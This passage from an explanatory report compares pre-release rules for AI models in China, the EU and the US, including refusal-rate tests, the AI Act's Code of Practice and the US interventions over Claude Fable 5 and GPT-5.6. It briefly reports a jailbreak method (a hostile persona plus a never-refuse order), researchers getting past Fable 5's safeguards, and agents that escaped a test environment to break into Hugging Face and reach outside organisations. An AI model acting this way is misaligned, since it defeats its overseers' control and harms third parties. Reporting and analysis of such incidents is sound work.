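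Real models show a milder form of this. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, tested 20 models on 2,303 Chinese questions. They took 2,100 from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard, and wrote the other 203 about China's constitution. Some models complied well by refusing ambiguous or borderline questions, while others complied about as well and still gave useful answers. The general test alone would not distinguish the two groups.

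The permitted bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects. Nine concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. Questions about how the National People's Congress works or about a famous revolutionary would presumably belong in this bank. A cautious developer would be tempted to avoid such subjects altogether.

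A model can fail this test through over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the rules allow. Suppose a developer builds the smallest allowed bank, with 500 questions, and includes 20 on each of the nine Chinese subjects. A model that refused all 180 of these would have a refusal rate of 36%, above the 5% limit. Refusing only the questions on two of the subjects would still give a rate of 8%.

But this test has two gaps. A model could refuse all 20 questions on one subject, such as history, and still have a refusal rate of only 4%. The standard also sets a minimum number of questions for each subject, not a minimum share of the bank. If the developer expanded the bank to 5,000 questions by adding harmless ones about jobs and health, the 180 questions about China would make up just 3.6%. The model could then refuse all 180 and probably pass. The standard's numerical limits don't prevent this,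 though an official who read the bank would likely notice.

### How often a borderline model passes

The result also depends on luck, because the refusal tests use samples of only 300 questions. With a pass mark of 95%, the model may answer at most 15 of the 300 forbidden questions. If the questions are independent and the model's true refusal rate is *r*, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{300}{k}(1-r)^{k}\,r^{300-k}$$

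A model whose true refusal rate on such questions is 93% passes about 10% of the time. At 95% it passes about 57% of the time, and at 97% about 98%. The test therefore distinguishes a 93% model from a 97% model quite well, but the result for a model exactly at the 95% mark is close to chance. A developer that wants to be confident of passing should aim for 97%.

The same calculation applies to permitted questions. A model needs a true refusal rate of about 3% to pass that test 98% of the time. A model whose true rates are exactly at both pass marks would pass both tests only about 32% of the time. The general test distinguishes more reliably between models just above and just below the pass mark because its samples are larger. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 90%, a model with a true rate of 88% passes about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% passes about 99% of the time.

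Real questions are not fully independent. If a bank contains many versions of the same question, the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, so luck affects the result more. The standard also doesn't limit how many samples a developer may draw for its own report, so the developer can try again. A model with a true rate of 93% has about a 28% chance of passing at least once in three fresh draws.

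### What the tests can and cannot detect

The tests should catch a model whose developer has made little effort to restrict it. Cui and colleagues found that Yi-34B, an early Chinese model, gave compliant answers to 73% of questions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to 76%. Models at that level would have almost no chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 similar questions. But Claude 4.5 scored 98% and GPT-5.1 scored 96%, though both come from American companies, so a high score on general content doesn't show that the developer has tuned its model to Chinese rules. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on core socialist values and the constitution, and an average over all 31 risks partly hides it.

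A model can also pass while failing completely on one subject. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must contain at least 500, of which 20 might concern ethnic hatred. A model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96%, and would pass a test of 300 randomly chosen questions about 95% of the time. It would probably pass the general test too, because questions on ethnic hatred may make up as little as 2.5% of its question bank and the pass mark allows 10% bad output. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this problem, but the standard doesn't have one.

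Rare failures are even harder to find. If a model gives a forbidden answer to one question in 1,000, a sample of 300 will contain no such answer about 74% of the time. If one turns up, the model still passes. This may be tolerable for a rude remark about people from another province, since the company can correct the model later, but it would be much less so if a single answer could do great harm.

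Users who want a forbidden answer also word their requests less plainly than the test questions. Cui and colleagues tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They told the models to adopt an anti-socialist persona and then added an order never to refuse. With both instructions, compliance fell from 89% to 61% for the foreign models and from 97% to 91% for the Chinese ones. The persona alone raised the Chinese models' compliance to 99%, perhaps because its openly political wording triggered their safeguards. The standard requires developers to monitor users' input for attacks but sets no pass mark for how well models resist them.

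Another problem is that a model can avoid harm without refusing to answer. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) reports that Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, the best of the Chinese models in its refusal test, refused only about 70% of risky questions, far below 95%. Yet its rate of harmful answers was 0.36%, so many of its answers were evidently neither refusals nor harmful. Under the Chinese standard, such an answer could pass the general test but would fail on a question that the model is supposed to refuse.

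All three scores also depend on who judges the answers. Cui and colleagues had three legal experts independently label 249 answers. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but the experts still disagreed on many answers. If a model's score is close to 90%, a stricter judge could fail it on the same answers. A model that passes its developer's own assessment can therefore fail when officials judge it, even if they ask similar questions.

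## What does the EU require before a model is released?

The EU's AI Act requires a company to prepare a set of documents before it releases a general-purpose AI model in Europe. If the model is one of the most powerful, the company must also notify the European Commission, test the model for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The EU has no equivalent of China's pass marks, and the company decides for itself whether to release the model. It doesn't need approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to order changes to a model or make the company withdraw it.

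### Duties for every general-purpose model

The basic duties are mostly about paperwork, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows.

| What the developer prepares | Are free open-source models exempt? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | Yes | The AI Office, if it asks |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Those companies |
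| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | No | The AI Office, if it asks |
| A summary of the training content | No | The public |

A developer from outside the EU usually also has to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers lose their exemptions if their model poses systemic risk.

The AI Office may never read most of these documents, because developers have to hand them over only on request. The training summary must be public, but many developers have published one with little detail or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

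The duties apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this includes building the model into a product and offering that product, so a developer that keeps the model's parameters private and offers only a chatbot still has these duties. Companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In China, a company that fine-tunes a model for a public chatbot needs a full filing of its own.

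### Extra duties for the largest models

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers usually estimate this number as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about $9\times10^{24}$ operations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over.

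The threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, not on what the model says. The extra duties therefore apply to a model above the threshold even if all its answers are harmless, and may not apply to a smaller model that spreads vicious rumours. A developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so it can often tell months before launch that a model will cross the threshold. From that point, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

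The European Commission can also designate an unreported model as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the further duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The article sets no numerical pass mark for any of this. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

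### From safety framework to Model Report

Article 55 is short, so a developer needs more detail to know what counts as an adequate evaluation. The Code of Practice provides it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps developers show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. It works roughly as follows:

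1. The developer writes a safety and security framework, a general policy for its most powerful models. The framework defines levels of risk, the safeguards for each level and the people responsible. The developer must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give the AI Office access within five business days after that.
2. For each model, the developer identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
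3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that the developer has already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.
4. It compares the results with the levels in its framework. If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds back the release.
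5. It describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead in a Model Report for the AI Office.

ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that the safeguards can include cleaning the training data and giving access to the model in stages. The developer has to go through the process before a major release and again before a significant update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing at the time.

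In China, an official can compare a model's score with a fixed threshold of 90% or 95%. Under the Code, the developer sets its own threshold, so the AI Office has to judge whether the threshold is reasonable and whether the developer kept to it. Compliance is therefore harder to check, but this approach may suit risks for which nobody yet knows the right threshold.

Of the four risks, harmful manipulation is the closest to ordinary content review. The Code's definition covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A rude or false answer about a politician wouldn't normally qualify.

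Under the Code, the AI Office must normally have access to the Model Report by the time the model is released. But a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials might therefore first read the full test results three weeks after the public has started using the model. Many summaries suggest stricter timing. ALLAI and the law firm BCLP, for example, both describe the report as due before the model goes on the market.

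Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but signatories must report within two days if a model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Signing the Code or staying out

About two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the Code by August 2025, when the duties began. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

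A developer that stays out of the code of practice still has all the duties in Article 55. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The act doesn't require the developer to wait for that assessment before releasing the model.

In practice, a company that has not signed the Code probably still has to produce something quite similar to a Model Report. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and has seen how the office deals with them. A company that refuses to sign avoids the Code's deadlines and formats but loses a ready-made way to show compliance.

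### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them by article. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), and order a company to comply, reduce risks, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (Article 93). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Article 101). A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer or refusing access, even if its model is harmless.

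Before issuing an order, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how leading developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. She added that some developers had not received a request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

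The AI Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had caused the most concern. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews investigation, reports that the office sent the requests after it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

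The incidents also raised the question of whether the act covers such models at all, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies can rely on the act's exemption for research and development, which also covers prototyping, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Real-world testing isn't exempt, but a company whose agent escapes by accident could argue that it never meant to run such a test.

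The Commission's best counterargument is that the act treats systemic-risk models more strictly. The Commission's 2024 guidance exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but only if they don't pose systemic risk. The duty to notify can also begin before training has finished, so the act applies to unreleased models in at least some respects. But a duty to notify doesn't necessarily mean the Commission can use all its other powers before release, and no court has settled the matter.

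Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the act was fully enforced and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had not used these powers to fine a developer or order one to withdraw a model.

Staff size may be one reason for caution. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. A team this small would delay launches if models needed its approval first. Because they don't, the more likely result is that new models are released without anyone in government having examined them closely. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides some outside help. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September it had access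 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

Conformity assessment is the closest thing in the AI Act to a product licence, and it applies to AI systems for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Before selling such a system, the developer must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, as makers of toys and machines do.

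Most developers assess their own systems, but an outside body must assess some biometric systems. If AI is part of a product that already needs outside inspection, as many medical devices do, that inspection also covers the AI requirements. In both cases, the developer can't sell the product until the assessor is satisfied. The assessor's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products.

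The act has clearer rules than China on changes after approval. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A company can therefore have some future updates assessed in advance, which the Chinese filing rules don't provide for.

A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it can write about anything. But if a company uses the same model to build a CV sorter, the company has to put the sorter through a conformity assessment. The assessor would examine whether the sorter treats applicants accurately and fairly, and would have little reason to check its output for political content.

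None of these high-risk requirements applies yet, because the EU postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reports a delay of 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until then, a medical device that contains AI still needs its ordinary inspection but doesn't have to meet the AI Act's additional requirements.

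The Omnibus didn't roll back any duty already in force, so the rules for general-purpose models continued, and the Commission's powers over them started on schedule. It also gave the AI Office more enforcement powers and banned "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, effective December 2026.

The delay may help national governments, which will supervise many of the high-risk systems. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026, only eight member states had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai.

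### Chatbots and search after launch

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, is the EU law that deals most directly with harmful content in chatbots. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they can't apply to a new chatbot before it launches.

ChatGPT became the first chatbot in this group on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, a term that is broader in the DSA than in the AI Act. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, to users' mental well-being and to elections.

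ChatGPT doesn't search the web for every answer, so it is uncertain how much of the service the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU audience. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from the other functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. By the same reasoning, answers that ChatGPT writes without searching could fall outside the designation.

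They also offer an argument for the broader reading. OpenAI must assess risks from the design of its service and its "related systems", and the chat function could be one of these. The uncertainty may matter less than it seems, because if the same model writes both search answers and ordinary chat replies, retraining it to reduce a risk in search will probably affect the chat replies too.

Designation also lets outsiders check the company's work. OpenAI will need independent audits, and approved researchers can request data from it. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, is already using this right to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. A regulator examining a chatbot before launch can't see effects like this, because they depend on how millions of people use it.

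One DSA duty applies before a release. A very large service must assess the risks of a new function before deploying it if the function is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In 2024, TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, and the Commission opened proceedings because the company had not submitted a risk assessment beforehand. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw it. The Commission acted quickly, but people were already using the function. If OpenAI adds a major function to ChatGPT's search in 2027, it will have to finish its assessment before the launch but will not need the Commission's consent.

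### The claim of "pre-market approval"

A developer can lawfully release a general-purpose model in the EU without any reply from the AI Office, even if officials never open the Model Report. Some comparisons of AI laws describe the EU as having pre-market approval, which is accurate for the few high-risk systems that will need an outside assessor but not for general-purpose models.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when a company's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It doesn't make an evaluation a condition of release, so most models could go on sale without one. This holds even if the Commission can evaluate models before release, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. News coverage of the new powers may add to the confusion about whether an evaluation is required.

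Article 93 supports the claim better, because it lets the Commission restrict a model's availability. If the act covers unreleased models, and the AI Office received a worrying safety framework some weeks before a launch, the Commission might be able to order the company to hold the model back. That would amount to a veto. But officials would have to notice the problem, gather evidence and probably hold a dialogue with the company before the launch date. Chinese officials face no such deadline, because the service stays offline while they review it. A European veto would also normally concern a systemic risk such as cyberattacks, so it would mostly be a capability review.

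If the act doesn't cover models before they reach the market, the Commission lacks even this power and can use its strongest measures only from the day of release. The outcome of the dispute over the escaped agents could therefore also determine whether the EU can stop a launch.

Developers could still end up seeking informal approval before release. A developer that risks a fine of 3% of its turnover has good reason to show the AI Office its plans early and to wait if officials seem unhappy. Virkkunen's months of close contact with some companies show that such conversations already take place, though there is no public evidence that they have delayed a release. China's chatbot tests also began as a practice that wasn't in the written rules.

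## What does the United States require before a model is released?

No US federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a generative model. California makes the largest developers publish safety documents by the day of release, and New York will have a similar law from January 2027. A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing for models that are unusually good at hacking. But later that month the government caused one company to withdraw its newest model and asked another to postpone a launch, and both companies waited for officials to agree before going ahead.

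### What the order provides

Most of the White House's order is about protecting government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which covers new models, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework.

The benchmarking process is used to measure cyber capabilities and set the threshold for covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, applies the threshold after consulting other officials. The threshold is also secret, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer therefore has little chance of challenging a decision. In China, by contrast, developers can read the pass marks in a national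 standard.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If the model will be covered, the developer can also help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. Early access is meant to let organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool. The order sets no criteria for choosing the partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

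The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, and the public release may come much later. For example, a developer might give a model to the government on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March and to the public in May. Officials would then have at least two months to form a view of the model before the public could use it.

The order gives developers limited protection against compulsion. The clause that rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance covers only Section 3, so an agency can still use its powers under other laws. Section 5 says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government for ignoring the clause. The lack of a licensing statute probably protects developers more. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without relying on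 an existing law, which the order doesn't do, or getting Congress to pass a new one.

### How the draft changed

In early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. The president eventually signed something close to that.

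The original draft called for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. That would have been expensive for companies that release a new model every few months. Officials argued for weeks about how strict the program should be, but the last changes seem to have been small. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

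### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The government was testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

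NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover evaluations before release and other research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that the center tests models after release, and that developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Examiners in Guangzhou similarly get a test account without moderation filters, though an examiner testing a model's capabilities needs such a version even more.

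The tests concern national security, including risks other than hacking. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

These agreements alone don't seem to have delayed a release. Testing under them is voluntary, and other offices were responsible for the interventions of June 2026. But outsiders are now less likely to learn of any such delay. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to report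 informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

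Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. The company still trained a new classifier, an AI-based filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

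Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The approved version has a new classifier that also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Chinese developers similarly retune their models for officials, but on political subjects.

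Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis for the order was doubtful. The Commerce Department cited an export rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to all foreign nationals. For foreigners inside the United States, it also had to show that Anthropic was "releasing" technology to them, although people who chat with a model never see its parameters or source code. The department could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the export rules already exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. One company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

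Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to offer it only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which describes this as the first such request before a release. OpenAI had planned an open launch. Instead, it gave access to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

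The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the program "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes it as an involuntary licensing regime. That description fits GPT-5.6, which OpenAI wanted to launch but held back until officials agreed. It fits Fable 5 less well, because the public already had the model when the government acted. In both cases officials were worried about what the models could help people do, so this was capability approval and had little in common with China's review of political answers.

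### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. This definition may be broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs. Officials from several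 offices take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, presumably because tests of an early version would reveal little about the final one.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is odd for a security review because mistakes with these models are the hardest to correct. But a voluntary American review would do nothing about the strong open-weight models from China. Mitchell (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that the administration might add open-weight models to the framework.

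Smaller developers have complained about the secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. A company that wasn't invited to the briefings can't prepare for the tests or tell investors how long a review might take.

### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes documentation duties similar to the EU's. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

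A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. The law cannot delay a launch, because no official has to read a report beforehand.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar disclosure duties and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The legislature's original bill would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor. Even under the ban, the developer would have been the first to judge the risk.

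The Trump administration wants a single federal policy to replace state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs White House advisers to work with Congress on legislation that would override those laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. In March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as not enacted.

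Congress has several other proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them. None of these appears to have become law by early December, and in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing legislation on mandatory testing.

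### Could Congress copy the Chinese procedure?

If Congress told an agency to question every chatbot about politics and keep it offline until the answers were acceptable, the courts would almost certainly strike the law down as a prior restraint, assuming a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

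The US government could not punish people for publishing some of the content on the Chinese list, let alone block it beforehand. Harming the national image isn't an offence, and under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), Americans may call for the overthrow of their government unless they intend to cause immediate lawless action and are likely to cause it.

State and city boards in the United States once had to approve films before cinemas could show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed this only under strict conditions. The censor had to prove that the Constitution did not protect the film, and had to either approve it quickly or go to court. Under the same conditions, a chatbot regulator could probably look only for narrow categories such as obscenity, and it couldn't block a service by failing to reply. It probably also couldn't prove that a chatbot's future answers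 would be obscene.

All this assumes that a model's output is protected speech, which the Supreme Court has yet to decide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at that early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. The argument for protection is that people at the company decide what the model learns and how it should answer, somewhat as editors shape a newspaper, while the argument against it is that nobody at the company chose, or even knew of, any particular sentence.

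Users may have the stronger claim, since the Constitution also protects the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had any. A court could reason the same way about a chatbot, and the Florida judge let the company invoke its users' rights.

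A review of a model's hacking ability has a better chance in court, because the government can argue that it is regulating what a tool does. But computer code can also be speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The order against Fable 5 also required an export licence. A licensing law with clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than a secret threshold.

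### Political leverage

A government that can delay a model's release can ask the company for something in return for approval. The James Madison Institute warned in May that any regulatory choke point would eventually become a tool of political power. The Center for American Progress suggests that the administration could give the latest model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee, or delay a company whose rival has the president's family among its investors. It also fears secret demands about what models may say, since the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

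Besides these hypothetical abuses, the think tank points to a real conflict. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration wants to designate the company a "supply chain risk". An order that took Anthropic's best models away from its customers during this dispute was bound to look like retaliation.

The administration has a reasonable reply to the charge that it only wanted to punish Anthropic. A source told Axios that officials intervened with OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had to wait too, although it was on better terms with the government and had a contract for classified military work. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

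Still, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a confidential letter that took effect immediately. The difference may be that Anthropic's model was already public. Nobody outside the process can check this because the threshold and the framework are both secret.

Critics disagree about the remedy. The James Madison Institute prefers that developers voluntarily share strong new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new legal powers. But officials delayed GPT-5.6 just by asking, so they would still have leverage without formal powers. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

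Developers already have some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress views the officials dislike. A company could rely on that ruling if an official demanded different political answers from a model as a condition of release, but it would have to sue the same government that reviews its next model.

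## Which other countries have required permission or registration?

For two weeks in March 2024, India told companies to get the government's permission before offering the public an "under-tested" AI model. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since passed binding AI laws, but all three allow companies to launch an ordinary chatbot without prior government approval. Russia planned a register of "trusted" models but dropped it before passing its own law.

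### India's permission rule

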